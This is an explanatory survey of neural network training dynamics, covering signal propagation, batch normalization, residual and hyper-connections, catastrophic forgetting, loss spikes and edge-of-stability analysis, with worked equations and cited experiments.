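The network becomes nonlinear as soon as training makes the two copies of $W$ differ. At depths up to 198 layers, it did about as well as a residual network, while an ordinary ReLU network of that depth did worse than a linear classifier. The experiment supports the account, but it doesn't separate the effect of preventing shattering from that of the network's orthogonal starting weights, which by themselves help deep networks train. The calculation also covers only the start of training, and Balduzzi and colleagues left open how shattering affects the rest of it.

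*Mean Field Residual Networks* (2017) applied the signal-propagation recursions to skip connections. In the simplest case, skip connections help because a tanh neuron's output stays between -1 and 1. Each branch with random output weights can therefore add only a limited amount of variance to the signal, so the variance grows at most in proportion to depth. The variance that a ReLU branch can add has no fixed limit.

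### Batch normalization and its failed explanation

Batch normalization works on one neuron at a time. If $z_i$ is the neuron's input for example $i$ in the batch, the method replaces it with

$$\hat z_i = \gamma \, \frac{z_i - \mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of $z$ over the batch, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

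Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 to reduce what they called internal covariate shift. Each update to the early layers changes the distribution of inputs that later layers receive, so the later layers must keep adapting. Fixing the mean and variance of those inputs should make their distribution more stable. Most researchers accepted this explanation for several years. More theoretical work followed a 2017 speech in which the researcher Ali Rahimi compared deep learning to alchemy.

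Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the internal covariate shift explanation by reintroducing the shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after each normalization, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. This made the activations less stable than in a network without normalization, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalized network without noise, and much better than the unnormalized one. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training.

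Stable means and variances may be the wrong measure of internal covariate shift, so Santurkar and colleagues also compared each layer's gradient before and after an update to the layers below it. If batch normalization reduced the shift, the two gradients should agree more closely, but they often agreed less. In a 25-layer linear network without normalization, they were nearly identical throughout training, while with normalization they were almost uncorrelated, even though the normalized network learned far better.

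One explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. In experiments that moved the weights along the gradient, the loss varied less in normalized networks, and early in training the gradient changed by almost two orders of magnitude less. A gradient that stays accurate over a longer distance allows a higher learning rate. Other ways of rescaling activations gave similar smoothness and training speed without stabilizing the activations' distributions. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, a 2021 survey, gives a related theorem that bounds the derivative of the loss with respect to a normalized layer's input.

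The noise experiment is strong evidence against the original explanation because it restored the supposed cause of the failure, but the failure did not return. The evidence for the smoothness explanation is weaker. Smoothness may just be another way to describe easier training with gradient descent, and the explanation doesn't identify what in the network produces the smoothness.

### Exploding gradients without skip connections

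Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, extended the mean-field theory to fully connected networks with batch normalization and found that the normalization itself makes gradients explode. Changing the weight variance does not help, because the normalization divides out the weights' scale.

For ReLU networks and large batches, a short calculation gives the rate. When a ReLU receives a standard Gaussian input, its output has a variance of $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2\pi}$, or about 0.34, and the next normalization scales this up to 1. On the way back, that multiplies the squared gradient by $1/0.34$, while the ReLU halves it. The net factor per layer is

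$$\frac{1/2}{\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2\pi}} = \frac{\pi}{\pi - 1} \approx 1.47$$

Over 50 layers, the squared gradient grows by a factor of about 200 million. Yang and colleagues proved that gradients explode to some degree for every activation function under which the batch's statistics settle into a symmetric pattern, including the common ones. The explosion is slowest in a linear network, where it disappears as the batch grows. Ioffe and Szegedy had conjectured the opposite, that normalization might bring the singular values of each layer's Jacobian close to 1.

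The theory gives a depth scale of $\xi = 1/\ln 1.47$, or about 2.6 layers. In training runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks stopped being trainable at a depth of about $16\xi$, and on MNIST, networks deeper than about 50 layers failed at every batch size. The multiplier of 16 came from measurement, not from the theory. The theory also predicts that deeper networks become trainable when the activation function is closer to linear, which Yang and colleagues confirmed for both tanh and ReLU.

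Networks of 10 to 50 layers trained despite exploding gradients because the first training step evened out the gradient sizes. The layers with the largest gradients receive the largest updates, so their weights grow most, and when normalization follows a layer, larger weights lead to smaller gradients. In the deepest networks this correction is too large, and the early layers then barely change. He and colleagues saw healthy gradients in their plain networks, but those gradients could still have exploded at the very start.

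### Why the combination works

*Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) explained why residual networks that contain batch normalization don't fail, even though batch normalization can make gradients explode.

In a residual network without normalization, He initialization gives each branch an output variance equal to that of its input, so adding the two doubles the variance at every block, and block $\ell$ outputs a variance of about $2^\ell$. With normalization inside each branch, the branch adds a variance of about 1 regardless of its input. Block $\ell$ then receives a variance of about $\ell$, and its branch supplies only $1/(\ell+1)$ of the output variance, which is 1 percent in the 99th block. Most blocks therefore start close to the identity function, and the gradient passes through them almost unchanged.

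If this is why normalization helps, shrinking the branches should work as well. De and Smith removed the normalization and multiplied each branch by an adjustable number $\alpha$, a method they call SkipInit. They trained networks of three depths on CIFAR-10, tuning the learning rate each time. The table gives accuracy on new images in percent, where $d$ is the number of residual blocks.

| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
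|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| No normalization, $\alpha$ starts at $1/\sqrt{d}$ | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| No normalization, $\alpha$ starts at 0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| No normalization, $\alpha$ starts at 1 | 93.0 | failed | failed |
| No normalization, whole block divided by $\sqrt2$ | 92.4 | 88.9 | failed |

The last row is a good control because dividing the whole block by $\sqrt2$ stops the activations from growing but leaves the branch as strong as the skip connection. The deepest network still failed. Networks with batch normalization on the skip path also failed at large depths. Trainability depends on the strength of the branch relative to the skip connection, and keeping the activations at a stable size is not enough.

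De and Smith's result also challenges Santurkar and colleagues' account, which holds that smoother losses help by allowing higher learning rates. De and Smith trained 16-layer residual networks at many batch sizes. With small batches, the best learning rate was about the same with and without normalization, but the normalized networks were still more accurate, so higher learning rates can't be the main benefit at small batch sizes. With large batches, higher rates did help. Both accounts may be partly right, since Santurkar and colleagues mainly studied plain networks, which have no residual branches to shrink.

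De and Smith's explanation came five years after the method it explains, but it predicted that a new kind of network would train at 1,000 layers. Interventions support it better than they support the earlier accounts. However, it covers only the start of training in networks with skip connections, and it doesn't explain why batch normalization still gives slightly higher accuracy.

### Rank collapse and the curse of depth in transformers

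Attention can also degrade signals, because each head outputs a weighted average of values from different positions, and repeated averaging makes the vectors at those positions more alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is Not All You Need* that in a stack of attention layers with no skip connections or MLPs, the vectors at all positions rapidly converge to the same vector. This is called rank collapse because the matrix of activations approaches rank 1. Skip connections counteract it by carrying each position's own vector forward.

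Noci and colleagues (2022) showed in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* how the collapse hinders training. Once every position holds the same vector, an attention head's output is the same wherever it attends. Changing the head's queries and keys then has no effect on its output, so their gradients vanish. Scaling down the residual branches according to depth prevents this, much as it does in image networks.

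Transformers usually replace batch normalization with layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position using that vector's own mean and variance. The original transformer normalized after adding the branch, $x \to \mathrm{LN}(x + F(x))$, which also rescales the skip path at every layer. Most large language models now use pre-normalization, $x \to x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, which does not rescale the skip path. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) credits pre-normalization with more stable training but notes that the activations grow from layer to layer.

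In De and Smith's calculation, each normalized branch adds about the same amount to a growing stream. This lets a very deep network start training, but it also suggests that late layers contribute so little that the network could do almost as well without them. Sun and colleagues named this the curse of depth in 2025. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models of different depths and found that layers in the deeper ones had less influence on later computations and were more redundant.

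Sun and colleagues proposed multiplying the normalization output in layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ to rebalance the layers. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on small language models, adopts this rule, but it does not seem to work at every depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing design, trained transformers with up to 512 layers. Models using the $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ rule got worse beyond 96 layers, while those with ordinary pre-normalization kept improving up to 256. Models that normalized after the addition diverged from 192 layers on. The comparison used only two runs per depth, and one at 512 layers, but the pattern remained when each method had its own best learning rate. The remedies for the curse of depth are less settled than the diagnosis, which mostly describes models that already existed.

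### Learning rates that carry over to larger models

Even with the theory of starting weights, researchers had to find the learning rate by trial and error, which is too expensive for the largest models. Greg Yang, who led the batch-normalization analysis, and colleagues addressed this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) with the maximal update parametrization, a set of rules for changing the starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider.

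The effects of random weights and trained updates scale differently with width. When a neuron has $N$ inputs and independent random weights, the terms it sums partly cancel, so the total grows as $\sqrt{N}$. An update pushes the weights in directions that match the inputs, so its effects reinforce each other and the total grows as $N$. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the width, so the neuron's output changes in proportion to $\eta N$. Making the hidden layers' learning rate proportional to $1/N$ keeps this change constant, so a rate tuned on a narrow network should, once scaled, suit a wide one.

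Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7 percent as much compute as the training. This was a prediction, since nobody had tuned the large model. The theory gives the rule for scaling, but researchers still have to find the settings by tuning a small model.

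Width is easier to handle than depth. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), Dey and colleagues extended the rules to depth with CompleteP, which multiplies each residual branch by $1/L$ in a network with $L$ layers. SkipInit's $1/\sqrt{d}$ suits random branches, whose contributions partly cancel, but trained branches can align, and their total may then grow in proportion to depth. CompleteP's stronger scaling accounts for this and is meant to keep every layer learning useful features while letting the learning rate carry over from shallow models to deep ones.

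### Hyper-connections and an old product of matrices

Skip connections changed little for almost a decade. Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones and let training decide how to mix them:

$$x_{\ell+1} = H_\ell \, x_\ell + \text{(the layer's output, shared among the streams)}$$

With four streams, $H_\ell$ is a four-by-four matrix that mixes them. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC*, a DeepSeek paper, that this mixing accounted for most of the improvement in the loss. But $H_\ell$ replaces the identity in the residual block, so a signal that crosses many layers is multiplied by the product $H_L \cdots H_2 H_1$. If each step amplified the signal by 10 percent, 84 steps would amplify it about 3,000-fold.

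Xie and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections and saw the loss surge and the gradients become erratic at around step 12,000. They measured the largest row and column sums of the product, which indicate the worst-case gain of the forward signal and of the gradient. The gain peaked near 3,000, compared with exactly 1 for an ordinary skip connection.

They then forced each $H_\ell$ to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are never negative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix averages the streams and cannot amplify them overall. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this holds at any depth. The training code approximates the constraint by rescaling rows and columns in turn, 20 times. The measured gain fell to at most about 1.6, and the surge disappeared. With four streams, training took 6.7 percent longer.

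This was a diagnosis, although Hochreiter's 1991 analysis concerned the same kind of product. The constraint is an imperfect causal test because the new design also changed how the model computes the mixing and how the layers read from and write to the streams. Despite its instability, the unconstrained model beat the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks, and the constrained model beat the unconstrained one on seven.

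Other developers have begun to use the method. *Motif 3* (2026), a language model report, describes a modified version with four streams. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that doubly stochastic tables restrict what the mixing can express, and that errors from the approximate rescaling can build up across layers. Having several streams also makes trained models harder to study. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream, so they can't be applied directly.

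## Why do networks lose old skills when they learn new ones?

A network that trains successfully can still lose what it has learned. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got all of them right. They then trained it only on the 17 "twos" facts. According to Robert French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, accuracy on the ones fell from 100 to 20 percent within five rounds of the new training, to 1 percent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget when they learn competing material, but much more gradually.

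Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same failure in networks that studied a series of items. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they studied others, and more learning could make them worse at telling studied items from new ones.

Researchers already knew that learning new things disturbs what a network has already learned, but they had often described the disturbance as mild. Ordinary training hides this effect because it shuffles all the examples together, so the old ones keep correcting the weights. The rapid loss of an old skill when training moves to a new one became known as catastrophic forgetting.

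### Overlapping representations

*Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) attributes forgetting to overlap between the network's representations of different inputs. In most networks, each input activates many hidden neurons and each neuron responds to many inputs, so changing the weights for one input affects others. A look-up table has no overlap, so adding a new entry leaves the old ones intact, but it can't generalize to inputs it hasn't stored.

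French measured the overlap between two inputs by taking the smaller of their activations at each neuron and averaging the results. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the smaller values are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which average to an overlap of 0.3. To reduce overlap, he changed the training so that each step slightly raised the activation of the one or two most active hidden neurons, lowered the rest, and adjusted the weights to match.

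French taught eleven associations to a network with eight hidden neurons, added a twelfth, and counted the rounds of training the network needed to relearn one of the originals. The ordinary network took 330 rounds on average. Sharpening one neuron cut this to 81 and sharpening two cut it to 53, but sharpening four gave no benefit. Overlap between the patterns rose and fell roughly in line with relearning time. French expected the method to reduce the network's ability to generalize, and his 1999 review reports that later work on sparse codes found such a reduction.

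The same idea follows from gradient descent. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for input $x$. A step of size $\eta$ on a new example changes the output for an old one by approximately

$$\Delta f(x_{\text{old}}) \approx -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x_{\text{new}})} \; \nabla_\theta f(x_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_{\text{new}})$$

The last factor is the inner product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the weights. It's large when both outputs depend on the same weights in the same way.

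In a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. Suppose the old and new inputs both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. If the output for the new input is too low by $e$, adding $e \, x_{\text{new}}$ to the weights corrects it. The same update also raises the output for the old input by $0.6e$, even if that output was already right. If the inputs were orthogonal, the old output wouldn't change.

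For a network's last layer, the gradient is the list of hidden activations, so the inner product measures much the same thing as French's overlap. This overlap is also why networks generalize, since correcting the output for one photograph of a cat helps with similar photographs.

### Two memory systems in the brain

The brain also learns by changing connections between cells, yet people rarely forget catastrophically. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain splits learning between two systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores a new experience quickly, then reinstates the memory many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, where connections change a little each time. The neocortex therefore learns new memories mixed in with old ones, much as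 a network does when it trains on shuffled examples.

McClelland and colleagues drew their main evidence from amnesia. Surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampal system from a patient known as HM, who then had great difficulty forming new memories. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, while older ones seemed intact. In some severe cases of amnesia, the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more. In two experiments on rats, hippocampal damage within a day of an experience left no measurable memory of it, but the rats remembered much more when the damage came later. Fading alone can't explain why an older memory would survive better than a recent one. McClelland and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern has been controversial, but they consider the evidence strong enough to build on.

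The theory also explains why two systems would be better than one. Neurons fire much more sparsely in the hippocampus than in the neocortex, and O'Reilly and Norman note in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory* that sparser activity reduces the overlap between memories. French's sharpening reduces overlap in a similar way. The neocortex can keep the overlap it needs to find what experiences have in common, as long as it learns slowly.

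Animals may sometimes forget as networks do. French's review describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. Having learned the 40-second interval before didn't help them relearn it any faster. But rats that had first learned both intervals together switched between them quickly.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, also works in artificial networks, but it requires keeping the old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) wanted a method that works without the old data, and in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* they took inspiration from mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow stronger and stay that way, and erasing those synapses removes the skill.

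Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), makes the weights that matter most for an old task harder to change. After learning task A, the network trains on task B with the loss

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the value that weight $i$ had after task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The importance $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on each weight. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffer for more important weights.

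EWC assumes that a good solution for task B exists near the one for task A, which is plausible because large networks have many solutions. It also assumes that the loss on task A is bowl-shaped around the old weights, and that each weight's importance can be judged separately.

The last assumption fails even in a linear model with two weights. If the old input is $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the old output unchanged, while raising both by that amount alters it. $F_i$ is the same for both weights, so EWC penalizes the harmless change as much as the harmful one.

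Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. Plain gradient descent forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning new tasks properly. EWC let the network learn new tasks while remembering the old ones, which shows that it matters which weights the penalty protects.

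They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, one game at a time, and capped the score for each game at 1, which represented human-level play. The total score stayed below 1 without EWC, but agents with EWC learned several games, although they also had a module for recognizing the current game and a few parameters reserved for each one. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on shuffled and rotated digits in a paper of the same name. They also found that networks forgot much less with EWC, but learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

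### Which layers and which tasks

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) investigated which layers of an image classifier are responsible for forgetting. They trained three kinds of network on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, then on the other five. During the second task, activations barely changed in the layers near the input but changed a lot in those near the output. Resetting the layers near the output to their weights from before the second task restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the same number of layers near the input helped much less.

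EWC and replay both reduced forgetting mainly by keeping the top layers stable, but a method that keeps weight updates orthogonal could tolerate arbitrarily large changes there.

The effect of task similarity was confusing at first. A network trained to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the second task also used objects than when it used animals. But a network that first learned two animals and two objects together forgot most about the categories that resembled the new ones. Ramasesh and colleagues explained both results by proposing that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, as measured by the network's own representations. The first network had not been trained to separate animals from objects, so it represented even animals as moderately similar to the objects it had learned. The second had learned to separate them, so learning new animals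 interfered little with the old objects, and vice versa.

They tested this by adding a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task, which led the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and reduced forgetting. When they blended the new images with the old ones in varying proportions, the network forgot most at intermediate levels of similarity.

The linear model shows how such a peak can arise. Suppose that it has two weights, that some setting of them fits both inputs, and that it has already learned the old one. The remaining error in the weights is orthogonal to the old input and has some length $r$. If the cosine between the inputs is $c$, the error on the new input is $r\sqrt{1-c^2}$ in size, and correcting it moves the old output by

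$$r \, c \, \sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

At $c = 0.6$ this is $0.48r$. It peaks at $0.5r$ when $c$ is about 0.71, then drops to $0.14r$ at $c = 0.99$, because very similar tasks share most of each correction but need only small corrections.

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) shows that a single measure of task similarity isn't enough to account for forgetting. In its experiments, a "student" network learns to imitate one fixed "teacher" network after another, each representing a task. Two teachers can be similar in the features they extract from the input or in how they combine those features into an output. When the tasks use similar features, forgetting is again greatest at intermediate similarity. In general, the two kinds of similarity interact, and they affect early and long-term forgetting differently.

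*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) studies when forgetting, defined as the average loss on all the tasks seen so far, eventually goes away. It calls an ordering of tasks catastrophic if the worst-case forgetting over possible datasets doesn't shrink to zero as training continues. For some orderings, it proves bounds on forgetting that shrink to zero whatever the data. In the two-input example, forgetting shrinks to zero if training alternates between the inputs. Each switch multiplies the remaining weight error by 0.6, so less than 1 percent is left after ten switches. But this depends on returning to the old task, which is a form of replay.

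### Lost knowledge and lost access

All these accounts treat a drop in accuracy as a loss of knowledge. Early researchers had reason to doubt this, because networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. Zheng, Cai and colleagues found a similar effect in language models (*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, 2025).

Zheng and colleagues trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps. After all the new training, they checked whether the facts had survived by briefly retraining the model on half of the original questions and testing it on the other half. It answered about 96 percent correctly. The retraining couldn't have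 taught the model those answers, so the model must have kept them from its earlier training.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a task. They traced this loss largely to the bottom layers. Freezing those layers raised accuracy on old tasks from 11 to 44 percent, while other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22 percent. Ramasesh and colleagues found the reverse in image classifiers, so forgetting doesn't occur in the same layers in every network.

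The term "task alignment" describes what is lost but not how it is lost. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer a mechanism in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose cities, employers and other attributes came from separate sets of answers. Then they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's set. Recall of the A facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, even though the fine-tuning data contained no A facts, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both sets, recall of the A facts declined slowly without the initial collapse.

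A simple memory model with two layers of weights shows the same pattern. Each fact has a key, a vector that identifies what the question is about. All the keys share a component, and the cosine between any two is about $\alpha$. As in the linear example, each correction for a new fact therefore moves the internal state of every old fact by about $\alpha$ times as much as it moves the new fact's own state. The early corrections all favour B's answers, so they add up to a shift that moves all the old states together. B's answers then score higher than A's on the old questions, even though the differences between the old states remain.

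The recovery comes from normalization, which keeps each state at a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it leaves less room for the part of the state that identifies an individual fact. At first this helps, because the individual parts for new facts still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, the shift gets in the way and training reverses it. In symbols, the shift $s$ grows as long as

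$$\sigma \gamma_{\text{shared}} > s \, \gamma_{\text{individual}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the individual part and each $\gamma$ measures how much that part of the state favours the correct answer. When Palit and colleagues removed the normalization, the A facts never came back.

They then tested the mechanism in trained models. In the small transformer, subtracting the average change in the old facts' logits eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, recall of previously learned facts fell and then recovered, as in the small model. After fine-tuning on the manufacturers of real products, recall fell and never recovered. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost facts, while removing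 a random direction of the same size had no effect.

The random-direction control makes this a well-tested local mechanism. Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model, however, and the two kinds of new facts may differ in other ways that affect recovery. The slow decline is also real forgetting, which they attribute to small changes specific to each fact. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, make a similar distinction for individual features. New training can reduce the capacity a network gives to a feature, or it can disrupt the way later layers read it. (Features stored in superposition, sharing the same dimensions, can interfere too.)

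*A Deafening Silence* (2026) instead traces much of the damage to the output embeddings, the weights that turn the final state into a score for each token. By freezing different parameters, it found that forgetting was concentrated in the embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in the new data. Its remedy, raising the small constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's divisor, suggests that Adam is partly responsible. This constant is usually so small that even a weight with tiny gradients can take full-sized steps. With a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ shrinks the step about a hundredfold.

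Raising $\epsilon$ for the output embeddings alone removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in seven stable setups, without harming new learning. Repairing the embeddings after training recovered less than 5 percent. In Palit and colleagues' memory model, the output weights for old answers barely change, but they trained that model with plain gradient descent, which takes small steps when gradients are small. The two results may therefore reflect different kinds of damage.

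### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

How much a model forgets also depends on how it learns the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Some copies learned to imitate written answers, while others learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded their own correct answers. At the same accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models kept much more of their performance on unrelated benchmarks. A robot-control model showed the same difference.

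Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's. They measured this by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y) \log \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

averaged over prompts, where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to answer $y$. Suppose a question has two correct answers and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. Changing these to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.02, while changing them to 0.99 and 0.01 gives 1.6. Both new models are always right, but the second has moved much further.

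To test this with little compute, the researchers trained a small network on clothing images and on a digit task where any even digit was a correct answer for an even number, and any odd digit for an odd one. They then fine-tuned it on the digit task alone. A single curve relating KL divergence to forgetting fitted the results from both training methods, explaining 96 percent of the variation. In the language models, a similar curve explained 71 percent.

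A better test was to train the network to imitate answers chosen to solve the digit task with the smallest possible divergence from the original model. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from producing a model close to the original, not from anything special about its updates. It tends to stay close because it learns from the model's own answers, which already had fairly high probability under that model. Penalizing wrong answers doesn't seem to be the cause, since a version that only rewarded correct ones also stayed close.

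The KL rule makes useful predictions without any old data, but Shenfeld and colleagues say the mechanism behind it isn't fully understood. It also doesn't fit neatly with Palit and colleagues' results. As their model learns about new people, its answers presumably keep moving away from the original ones, yet its recall of old facts improves for a while. A curve on which forgetting always rises with divergence would not show that recovery.

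### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, which is a different failure from forgetting old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks and found that standard methods gradually became worse at learning new ones, until deep networks did no better than shallow ones. Their remedy was to keep resetting a small fraction of little-used neurons to random starting weights. EWC, by contrast, preserves old skills by making weights harder to change.

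### Why no remedy has ended the problem

The interference formula predicts how one small step changes one old output, but not how much a large model will forget over a whole training run, because the gradients change as the weights move. Researchers also cannot list every skill of a large language model and compute how much each one overlaps with the new data.

Each remedy has a drawback. Replay needs old data, which the people fine-tuning a model often don't have. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already produces a correct answer some of the time, so it is poorly suited to teaching facts the model has never seen. Reducing overlap weakens the generalization that makes neural networks useful. OLMo learned the manufacturers of real products faster than facts about invented people, because a product's type is a clue to what kind of company makes it. But according to Palit and colleagues,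 the shared direction that helped OLMo use those clues also kept it from retrieving the old facts.

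## Why does the loss suddenly jump during large training runs?

Training can also fail when the task and data stay the same. In a loss spike, the loss falls smoothly for thousands of steps and then jumps. It may come back down within a few steps, or stay high and ruin the run. Spikes are hard to study because the worst ones occur in the largest models, which are too expensive to train repeatedly.

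### PaLM and OPT

The best-known case is Google's PaLM (2022), whose loss spiked about twenty times, according to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), even though the team clipped large gradients. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) puts the number in the dozens. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not recur.

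The team then trained the model on the skipped batches again, starting from a different state, and saw no spike, so those batches don't contain text that would upset any model. The weights at the checkpoint were also still usable, since training continued from them on other data. A spike therefore seems to require both a particular batch and a particular state of the run, which includes Adam's running averages as well as the weights. The test doesn't show what is wrong with that state.

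Meta's team kept a logbook while training OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, and published it. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) cites it as a rare example of a complete record of daily problems. Besides restarting from earlier checkpoints with a lower learning rate, the team found early in training that clipping gradients at 0.3 instead of 1.0 helped. *OPT* (2022) reports these repairs without a theory of why they worked. (Hardware failures, a separate problem, led to at least 35 manual restarts.)

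### The stability limit

The simplest model of a diverging run is a bowl-shaped loss with one weight. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the curvature. If the curvature is 10 and the learning rate is 0.19, each step multiplies the distance by −0.9, so the weight overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. After 50 steps, 0.5 percent of the distance is left. At a learning rate of 0.21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the distance has grown 117-fold.

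A real network's loss has a different curvature in each direction. The largest curvature is called the sharpness, and it equals the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. As the learning rate $\eta$ rises, the sharpest direction becomes unstable first, so the bowl model predicts divergence whenever sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$.

### Training at the edge of stability

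In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks with plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the noise of random batches. Sharpness usually rose to about the limit of $2/\eta$, then hovered there. At a learning rate of 0.01, for example, it would climb to about 200. The loss no longer fell at every step, but it kept falling over longer stretches. Cohen's team called this the edge of stability.

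Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why such a run doesn't diverge. A quadratic bowl has the same curvature everywhere, but a network's curvature changes as its weights move. An oscillation of size $x$ along the sharpest direction adds about $Sx^2/2$ to the loss, where $S$ is the sharpness. Gradient descent can reduce this term by moving the weights in other directions to where $S$ is smaller, and a larger oscillation makes this push stronger. Sharpness then falls back below the limit and the oscillation dies away.

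Adam needs a different limit. For each weight it keeps running averages of the gradient $g$ and of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

It then moves the weight by $-\eta\, m_t/(\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, typically $10^{-8}$. (The full algorithm also corrects both averages for starting at zero.) Dividing the step by $\sqrt{v_t}$ has the same effect on stability as dividing the curvature by it. Stability therefore depends on the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest curvature after this division. It can rise without any change in the loss surface if $v_t$ shrinks.

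The average in $m_t$, called momentum, raises the limit. With $v_t$ held fixed and absorbed into the curvature, the distance from the minimum follows

$$\theta_{t+1} = \big[(1+\beta_1) - \eta(1-\beta_1)\lambda\big]\theta_t - \beta_1\theta_{t-1}$$

At the limit the weight jumps back and forth without getting closer or further away, so $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_{t-1} = -\theta_t$. Substituting this gives

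$$\lambda = \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

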